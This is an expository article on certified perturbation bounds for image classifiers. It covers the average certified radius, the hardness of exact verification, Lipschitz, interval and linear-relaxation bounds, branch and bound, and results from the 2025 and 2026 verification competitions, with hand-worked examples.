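# Certified perturbation bounds as a measure of classifier robustness, and how training changes their average size

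## What a perturbation bound around an input measures

A certified perturbation bound is a distance for a given input such that any smaller change to the input provably leaves the classifier's decision the same. Researchers average these bounds over a test set and use the average to rank methods of training classifiers to withstand tampering. The average can grow even while the classifier gets more answers wrong.

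A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score, and an input that crosses it gets a different label. In ordinary neural networks, the boundary is often so close to a photograph that a change too faint for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can change the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a perturbation that changed a network's label for a picture of a whale to "turtle". *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows a handwritten 1 that was classified as a 3 and a car that was classified as a truck.

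The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers and a perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation is the largest absolute change in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images.

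The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms permit very different perturbations. Bastani and colleagues disregarded perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ norm above 20, on the scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255. Within that limit, all 3,072 values in an image can change by 20 steps at once, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 4.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) charts the field's progress at a much smaller $\ell_2$ limit, 36/255. Within that limit, an attacker could change one value by 36 steps or every value by about two thirds of a step.

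### The distance and its two brackets

The flipping distance of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision $F(x)$:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\|x' - x\| : F(x') \neq F(x)\}.$$

The infimum is there because the boundary itself may belong to either side, so the smallest flipping change may be one that an attacker can approach as closely as he likes and never quite reach. The literature has several names for this quantity. It is the "robustness radius" in the work of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, and the "minimum adversarial distortion" for Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, who note that computing it exactly is NP-complete for a common type of network. Researchers therefore bracket it:

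$$\text{certified radius} \;\leq\; \text{flipping distance} \;\leq\; \text{attack distance}.$$

The certified radius is a distance within which someone has proved that no perturbation flips the classifier's decision. A weak proof gives a small radius, even at an input far from the decision boundary. The attack distance is the size of a perturbation that a search has found to flip the decision. The nearest flip can be no farther away than this, but it may be much nearer.

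The distance an attack finds to the decision boundary depends on how well it searches. On GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method found perturbations that averaged 0.19% of the image's norm. An older one-step attack, run at a strength that fooled the network on 90% of images, gave 4.7%, which made the same network look about 25 times as robust. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one search method. The new network was more robust than the old one when measured by that method, but not when measured by their own, more accurate method. A larger attack distance can therefore mean that the boundary has moved away from the input, or only that the attack has become worse at finding it.

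### The linear case, with numbers

For a linear classifier the brackets close, and the distance has an exact formula. Take two labels and a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant; the classifier returns one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, and to flip the decision that change must cancel $s(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the change at $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, so the perturbation needs an $\ell_2$ norm of at least

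$$\rho_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

and a step straight along $w$ achieves it. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Hölder's inequality caps the change at $\|w\|_1 \|\delta\|_\infty$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

$$\rho_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The best attack under this norm moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that hurts.

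Let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The score $w \cdot x + b$ is $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$. Since $\|w\|_2 = 5$ and $\|w\|_1 = 7$, the $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $5/5 = 1$ and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is $5/7$, or about 0.71. The shortest $\ell_2$ step to the boundary is $(-0.6, -0.8)$. It moves $x$ to $(1.4, 0.2)$, where the score is zero, and going any further in that direction flips the label.

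In the same example, an attack that changes only the first coordinate needs a step of 5/3, which gives an attack distance of about 1.67. A proof that uses only a crude upper limit of 7 on $\|w\|_2$ certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of $5/7$, or about 0.71. The true value of 1 lies between the two.

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten changes no decision, because the sign of the score stays the same. The margin, which is the score of the chosen label minus the highest score of any other, grows from 5 to 50 (taking the two labels' scores as $s(x)$ and 0). But the norms of $w$ also grow tenfold, so the distances remain 1 and 5/7. A large margin is therefore evidence of a safe distance only if one also knows how fast the score can change as the input moves.

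With more than two labels there is one such boundary for every rival label, and the flipping distance is the smallest of the distances to them:

$$\rho_2(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{s_c(x) - s_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|_2},$$

where $c$ is the chosen label. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up. Suppose one rival trails by 1 point and the difference in weights has norm 0.5, while another trails by 3 points with a norm of 3. The boundary with the first is 2 away and the boundary with the second only 1.

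The choice of norm, which made little difference in two dimensions, makes a large difference for an image. If all 3,072 weights have the same absolute size, then $\|w\|_1$ is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times $\|w\|_2$. An image one unit from the boundary in $\ell_2$ is then 0.018 away in $\ell_\infty$, which is less than five brightness steps per value.

### From one input to a test set

To turn a distance at one input into a property of the whole classifier, Wang and colleagues looked at inputs drawn from the data. They defined the "astuteness" of a classifier at radius $r$ as the share of these inputs on which it is correct and has a flipping distance of at least $r$. They rejected requiring a minimum distance at every input because any real boundary has points right beside it, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could meet the requirement. Nobody can measure astuteness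 directly without certified lower bounds. Replacing the flipping distance with the certified radius gives certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Certified accuracy can be lower than astuteness on the test set, but never higher.

Certified accuracy plotted against the radius $r$ forms the radius-accuracy curve, which starts at or near the clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed inputs classified correctly) and never rises. The curves of two classifiers often cross, in which case which one is more robust depends on the radius that matters to the user. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) lists two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same training recipe but different amounts of random noise. The first had 75% clean accuracy, 43% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, and none at 1.0.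 The second had 47% clean accuracy and 34% certified accuracy at 0.5, but 21% at 1.0 and 5% at 2.0.

To get a single number for such cases, Zhai and colleagues took the mean certified radius over the test set, counting wrong decisions as zero. This is the average certified radius (ACR). The first classifier scored 0.416 and the second 0.458, so the second ranked higher even though it misclassified more than half of the clean images.

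The ACR equals the area under the radius-accuracy curve. To see why, write $R_i$ for the certified radius of input $i$, and note that any non-negative number is the length of the interval from zero up to it:

$$R_i = \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[R_i \geq r]\, dr.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Average both sides over $n$ inputs and move the sum inside the integral:

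$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n R_i = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[R_i \geq r]\, dr.$$

The left side is the ACR. The integrand on the right is the share of inputs with a radius of at least $r$. For every positive $r$, this share is the certified accuracy at $r$, because a misclassified input has radius zero and so isn't counted.

Suppose a classifier gets one of five test inputs wrong and the other four right, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. The radii sum to 3.0, so the ACR over all five inputs is 0.60. The curve is at 4/5 until $r = 0.2$, 3/5 until 0.5, 2/5 until 0.8 and 1/5 until 1.5. The areas under these four steps are 0.16, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.14, which also sum to 0.60.

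Counting wrong decisions as zero is a convention, and other averages in the literature treat them differently. Suppose the misclassified input in the example has a proved distance of 0.9 around its wrong answer. Then suppose that after retraining, the classifier also gets the second input wrong, with a proved distance of 0.4 around the new wrong answer, and nothing else changes.

| Treatment of wrong decisions | Average before | Average after |
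|---|---|---|
| Counted as zero (the ACR) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Left out | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Counted like any other input | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The classifier has become worse on one input and better on none, and only the ACR falls. Averaging over correct decisions only is the same as dividing the ACR by the share of correct ones, so a classifier can raise that average by failing on its most fragile inputs. The ACR can also rise when the classifier starts getting an input wrong, if the radius around another input grows enough. If the largest radius in the example also rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the ACR after retraining is 0.62, higher than at the start, although clean accuracy has dropped from 80% to 60%.

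The older averages match other rows of the table or none of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each attack distance by the norm of its image, then averaged over all test images, including misclassified ones. Bastani and colleagues defined "adversarial frequency" as the share of inputs with a flipping distance of at most some threshold $\epsilon$, and "adversarial severity" as the mean distance among those inputs. This mean can fall even when the network becomes more robust. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and two inputs have distances of 0.2 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.35. If the second distance rises to 0.7, that input is no longer counted and the mean drops to 0.2, which makes the network look less robust. The frequency halves at the same time, and Bastani and colleagues considered frequency the more important measure.

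An ACR is also specific to one norm. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) reported that a single CIFAR-10 classifier had an ACR of 0.742 in $\ell_2$ and 0.783 in $\ell_1$, the norm that adds up the absolute changes. These figures are on different scales, so one cannot be substituted for the other.

### What the bound leaves out

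A radius proved in one norm gives some protection in another, though often very little. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) convert an $\ell_2$ radius to other norms. The radius stays the same for $\ell_1$, but for $\ell_\infty$ it is divided by the square root of the number of input values. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore rules out $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps.

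Some changes that look harmless are large in every norm. If a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall on a black background, shifts one pixel to the right, 20 pixels go dark and 20 others light up. The $\ell_2$ distance is about 6.3, far beyond the radii in Zhai and colleagues' table. Mangal and colleagues grant that norm balls do not capture rotations and shifts, but defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement. They also point out that researchers have reused its methods by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel values. This answers the objection for transformations that someone has written as a formula, but Mangal and colleagues argue that no such formula exists for resemblance in general.

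The proof at one input does not extend to other inputs either, so a test set supports only a statistical estimate for new inputs from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, certified accuracy at one fixed radius on 10,000 independent test images lies within 1.4 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. With 500 images, the margin is about 6 points. Mangal and colleagues prove that this true value is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, assuming that inputs of different classes lie at least twice the radius apart and that the correct label does not change within the radius. If the data drift after deployment, this lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

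A wrong answer can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that returns the same label for every input, with a constant confidence of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, though most of the answers are wrong. The zero convention handles this in a test set, because the researcher has the correct labels. A classifier in use has no such labels, so it can certify a mistaken answer, or its answer to an image that an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues allow that altered images may tend to get smaller certificates, since they usually sit near a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. The risk of certifying such answers is the strongest point in their case that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

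Mangal and colleagues had taken the opposing position two years earlier. One of their theorems concerns a system that accepts only inputs with a certificate of at least $\epsilon$, and an attacker who can move an input by at most $\epsilon$. If the system accepts the attacker's input, the original lies inside the certified ball around it and gets the same label. The attack therefore hasn't changed the label, though the label may have been wrong already.

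Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the attacker's budget, meaning how far the attacker can move an image. Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the boundary and the system requires a certificate of 0.5. An attacker who can move the image by 0.5 gets it at most 0.2 past the boundary, where no valid certificate can exceed 0.2, so the system rejects it. To pass the check, the attacker would have to get the image at least 0.5 past the boundary, which means moving it by at least 0.8. An attacker who can move it by 1.5 may get it 1.2 past the boundary, where a certificate of 0.5 is available, and the system then accepts the wrong label with a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee where the budget is known, but question whether real attackers keep to it.

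Cullen and colleagues also warn of "security theater", in which users hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other defences. They accept that partial protection is still protection, but argue that complacency may outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on how the framing of certificates shapes users' expectations. A more concrete worry is that attackers who can read the certificates can use a radius to rule out a region when searching for an input that changes the prediction. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

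## Lower bounds proved from a network's weights

The distance formula for a linear classifier works because the score changes at the same rate everywhere, but in a neural network the rate depends on the input. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs zero. When every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the formula applies, but only to the inputs that produce that combination of states. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations.

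*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image classifiers. But each ReLU can be on or off, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations, far too many to check one by one.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

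Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Deciding whether a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ flips a decision is a problem of this type. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it, but a fast algorithm for always finding one would solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

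The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. Give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and write $1 - x$ for the negation of $x$. One ReLU then evaluates a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if any term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With $n$ clauses, the outputs sum to $n$ exactly when every clause is true.

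The inputs of a network can also lie between 0 and 1, which would break the encoding. If every input is 1/2, the terms of each clause sum to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the puzzle. Katz and colleagues added a condition to exclude such inputs, but the one they printed, $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon) \leq \epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$, holds for every $x$ from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. The encoding can be repaired with the function $g(x) = x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The margin is then $n$, minus the sum of the clause outputs, plus the sum of $g$ over all inputs. It is positive when every input is 1/2, and can fall to zero within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1/2 from that point only if the puzzle has a solution. Computing a flipping distance is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

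Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, for the $\ell_1$ norm, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true distance unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm. Here $n$ is the number of neurons, so for 10,000 neurons the factor is about 9.2. Both theorems are about the worst possible networks, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

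Researchers therefore usually settle for a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. Such a bound is called sound, even if it is far below the true minimum. If the bound is positive, no perturbation in the ball flips the decision, but if it is zero or negative, the decision may or may not be safe.

### A network with two units

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Let its margin be

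$$m(x) = 1 + \text{relu}(x_1) - \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2),$$

where $\text{relu}(y) = \max(0, y)$. At $x = (0, 0)$ the margin is 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a ball of size $\epsilon$ around this point lets each coordinate range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

The exact distance follows from the inequality $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) \leq \text{relu}(x_1) + \text{relu}(x_2)$. Substituting this into the margin cancels $\text{relu}(x_1)$ and leaves $m(x) \geq 1 - \text{relu}(x_2) \geq 1 - \epsilon$. The margin is therefore positive for every $\epsilon$ below 1, and it is exactly zero at $(0, 1)$, so the flipping distance is 1. In a network with thousands of units, nobody can spot such a cancellation by eye, and automatic methods capture only part of it.

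### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves by a distance $d$, the margin changes by at most $Ld$. It therefore stays positive at every distance below

$$\frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

The simplest way to find such a Lipschitz constant is to compute one for each layer and multiply them, an approach that Weng and colleagues trace to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the constant of a layer's weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because its output never changes by more than its input.

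In the example, the first layer has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so its constant is 2. The output layer has the single row $(1, -1)$, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4 and the certified radius is $1/4$. The output cannot change at a rate of 4, because both hidden units would have to change at a rate of 2 in opposite directions. The first unit can change only at a rate of 1, and it never falls when $x_1$ rises. Multiplying the norms discards information about which units change and in which direction. These losses compound with depth, and Weng and colleagues found the resulting bounds close to zero on deep networks.

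Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) obtained a tighter bound by using the slope only near the input. For the chosen label $c$ and a rival $k$, take the steepest slope of the difference between their scores within a distance $R$:

$$L_k(R) = \max_{\|y - x\| \leq R} \|\nabla s_c(y) - \nabla s_k(y)\|_*.$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient, the list of slopes in each input coordinate. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the one that matches the perturbation, as in the linear case: the sum of absolute values for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and the ordinary length for $\ell_2$. This is the cross-Lipschitz constant, "cross" because it concerns two scores at once. It holds only inside the ball of size $R$, so the certificate cannot extend beyond $R$:

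$$\text{radius} = \max_R \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{k \neq c} \frac{s_c(x) - s_k(x)}{L_k(R)} \right\}.$$

In the example, the margin has four possible gradients, depending on which units are active: $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The last has the largest sum of absolute values, 2, and applies where $x_1$ is negative and $x_1 + x_2$ is positive. All four regions meet at the origin, so every ball around it has $L = 2$, however small, and the certified radius is $1/2$. The Lipschitz bound applies this steepest slope to the whole ball, but an attacker starting at the origin can't follow it for long. He has to lower $x_1$ to enter the steepest region, and using the full slope there requires raising $x_1$, which takes him back out.

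At $(1, 0)$, where the margin is also 1, using only nearby slopes gives a larger certified radius. In any ball around this point with radius less than 1, $x_1$ stays positive, so the only gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The local constant is 1 and the certified radius is 1, which is the exact distance. The constant for the whole input space is still 2, which certifies a radius of only $1/2$.

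Hein and Andriushchenko analyzed networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. According to Weng and colleagues, a later score called CLEVER extends the theory to ReLU networks, but it does not give a certified bound because it estimates the local Lipschitz constant from samples. Their algorithm Fast-Lip instead computes a guaranteed upper bound on that constant.

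### Intervals

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of every value in the network. The ball gives each input a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible result pairs positive weights with the lowest values and negative weights with the highest. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, gives formulas equivalent to

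$$\text{lowest}_i = b_i + \sum_{w_{ij} > 0} w_{ij} l_j + \sum_{w_{ij} < 0} w_{ij} u_j,$$

with $l$ and $u$ swapped for the highest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the range of its output. These output ranges are the input ranges for the next layer, and so on to the margin.

In the example, $x_1$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $x_1 + x_2$ between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. The first ReLU therefore outputs between 0 and $\epsilon$, and the second between 0 and $2\epsilon$. The margin is at least $1 + 0 - 2\epsilon$, which is positive for $\epsilon$ below $1/2$. No input reaches this lower limit, because $x_1$ would have to be zero or less for the first unit to output 0, and equal to $\epsilon$ for the second to output $2\epsilon$. The interval calculation allows this combination because it bounds the two units separately, even though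 both depend on $x_1$.

Bounding the two labels' scores separately can cause the same loss in the last layer. Suppose the chosen label's score is some $a$ between 0 and 5, and the rival's score is always $a - 1$. Separate ranges allow a chosen score of 0 and a rival score of 4, for a margin of $-4$, although the true margin is always 1. Tang avoids this by subtracting the rival's weights from the chosen label's weights before computing the range.

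Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network, and Tang describes it as more scalable but coarser than other relaxations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the training methods with the best certified results rely on it even though its bounds are loose.

### Linear relaxation

Weng and colleagues' algorithm Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. Only units whose state is uncertain need this. If a unit's input is positive throughout the ball, the unit is already linear, and if the input is always negative, the output is zero. For an input that ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the lines are

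$$\frac{u}{u - l}\, y \;\leq\; \text{relu}(y) \;\leq\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(y - l).$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower one runs parallel to it through the origin.

The method bounds the margin from below by working backwards from the output. It replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with the unit's lower line, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. Once the first layer's units have been replaced, the lower bound is a linear function $a \cdot x' + c$ of the perturbed input $x'$, and its minimum over the ball is $a \cdot x + c - \epsilon \|a\|_*$. Each unit's lines depend on its values of $l$ and $u$, which come from applying the same procedure to the part of the network up to that unit. With this method, Weng and colleagues computed bounds for networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons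 within tens of seconds on one processor core.

In the example, both units have ranges centred on zero, so both slopes are 1/2. The first unit has a positive coefficient, and its lower line gives $\text{relu}(x_1) \geq x_1/2$. The second has a negative coefficient, and its upper line gives $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) \leq (x_1 + x_2)/2 + \epsilon$. Put together:

$$m(x) \;\geq\; 1 + \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - \epsilon \;=\; 1 - \frac{x_2}{2} - \epsilon \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{3\epsilon}{2}.$$

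The certified radius is $2/3$. It is larger than the interval radius because both lines keep $x_1$ as a variable, so the two $x_1/2$ terms cancel. The bound is still loose because it treats each ReLU separately. The first unit's lower line touches the ReLU only at $x_1 = 0$, and the second unit's upper line touches it only when $x_1 + x_2$ is $2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$. No input in the ball meets both conditions, so the bound is never reached.

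CROWN, a closely related method, allows other lower lines. Any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. As Tang describes it, CROWN picks the one that leaves the smallest area between the lower and upper lines. With a slope of $\alpha$ for the first unit, the bound in the example becomes

$$m(x) \geq 1 - \epsilon\left(\left|\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| + \tfrac{3}{2}\right).$$

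A slope of 0 or 1 gives a radius of $1/2$, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1/2 gives the best value, $2/3$. All these slopes leave the same area because the range is symmetric around zero, so area is only a rough guide to the quality of the final bound. The verification tool α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound directly, its developers write in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

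### From a yes-or-no proof to a radius

In the two-unit network, one can solve for the $\epsilon$ at which the bound reaches zero. In a larger network, the range of every unit and the slopes of its lines depend on $\epsilon$, so there is usually no simple formula to solve. Researchers instead start with one ball size that has a proof and a larger one that doesn't, test the size halfway between them, and repeat with the half that contains the change from proof to no proof. Starting from 0 and 1, the linear relaxation with slope 1/2 gives the following steps.

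| Ball size tried | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Proof | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | No proof | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.0625 | Proof | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | −0.03125 | No proof | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After ten steps the interval is less than 0.001 wide. Its lower end is the certified radius, the largest size with a proof. Its upper end only marks where this method of proof stops working. It is not a limit on the flipping distance, since the true value of 1 lies well outside the interval.

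When an exact method fails to prove that a decision is constant within a given distance, it returns an input that flips the decision, so it can give both upper and lower bounds on the smallest distance at which a flip occurs. On one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues found a flip within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that there was none within 0.025. Larger distances tend to take longer to verify. On another input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 but about four hours at 0.1.

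### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns a loose bound into an exact answer by dividing the problem into smaller ones. The program first computes a lower bound over the whole ball. If the bound is not positive and the program has found no input that changes the classification, it picks a ReLU whose state is uncertain and creates two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. In each subproblem that unit is linear and needs no relaxation, and the ranges of other units may shrink. Subproblems with a positive bound are finished, and the program splits the rest again.

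Take the two-unit network with $\epsilon = 0.9$. Linear relaxation gives $1 - 1.35 = -0.35$, which settles nothing. Now split the first unit:

- With $x_1 \leq 0$, the first unit outputs zero. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ ranges from $-1.8$ to $0.9$, so the upper line for the second unit has slope 1/3. The bound is $1 - \epsilon = 0.1$, and this half is finished.
- With $x_1 \geq 0$, the first unit outputs $x_1$. The sum ranges from $-0.9$ to $1.8$, the slope is 2/3, and the bound is $1 - 4\epsilon/3 = -0.2$. This half needs another split.

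Splitting the second unit within the unfinished half removes the last relaxation. If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, the margin is $1 + x_1 - x_1 - x_2 = 1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If the sum is negative, the margin is $1 + x_1$, which is at least 1. Every subproblem now has a positive bound, so no perturbation of up to 0.9 flips the decision. The same steps work for any $\epsilon$ below 1 and recover the exact distance.

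The program would have needed only one split if it had split the second unit first. When that unit is inactive, the margin is at least 1. When it is active, using slope 1 for the first unit's lower line gives $m \geq 1 + x_1 - (x_1 + x_2) = 1 - x_2$, which is again at least 0.1. With the old slope of 1/2, the bound would still have been $-0.35$. A good tool therefore has to choose well which unit to split, and choose new slopes after each split.

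Branch and bound always terminates for a ReLU network if it solves the final subproblems exactly. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the margin is linear on the remaining set of inputs, and a linear program finds its minimum. A network with $n$ ReLU units can have $2^n$ such subproblems in the worst case, so the method can still take exponential time, consistent with the hardness result, and its success depends on closing most branches early.

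*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Katz and colleagues' algorithm follows this pattern. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes its main idea as putting off splitting as long as possible. The algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units fixed the states of all the others. To prove one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, they needed 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible cases. The proofs still took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and four more networks ran out of time.

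### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares these methods by giving every tool the same networks and questions, such as whether any perturbation in a given ball changes a given decision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of questions, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The rules in both years allowed at most six hours of computing per set, on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, most of these machines had a single graphics processor. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear relaxation with branch and bound, won in both years.

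In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Almost a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and it decided all of those. On the remaining questions its share was 91%. The results for individual sets varied much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Time limit per question | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
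| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 160 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 177 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s on average | 18 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much the tools have improved since 2017, when the same networks took hours, though the hardware has improved too. The other rows show that the number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well. Some of the VGG-16 questions let the attacker change only a single pixel, while others cover all 150,528 input values. The transformers are small, but some of their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, so the tool's success rate on ordinary test images would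 probably be higher.

One set of networks came with results for unselected images. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers had gone through certified training, which is meant to make proofs easier, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%, depending on the network.

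Undecided images can make it unclear which of two classifiers is more robust. Among Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks, the standard one had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for perturbations of up to 2/255 per value, with 6.6% of images undecided. A wider one had 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. If every undecided image were correctly classified and robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be the more robust one.

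For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 questions from the six networks. In his own runs, 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, 18 had timed out, and the other 24 had been easier. With an average time limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, and no other tool decided more than 33.

A high count of proofs is useful only if the proofs are correct. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 decisions robust, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Ladner and colleagues' report lists no penalty for ACT there, but the proposers had removed most images with a known flip, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. No tool found a flip for any of the 200 decisions, so a program that always answered "robust" would also have got a perfect score. ACT drew ten penalties on other sets, which is a reason to treat its result here with caution until someone checks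 it.

Established tools also received penalties, which are given for both wrong answers and missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94. α,β-CROWN received one, on a set built to contain flips that ordinary attacks miss. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers produced the code in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Rounding is another source of error. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but most tools use ordinary floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools output a proof with each claim of robustness, so that a separate program could check the proof without relying on the tool.

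## Lower bounds proved by sampling noise

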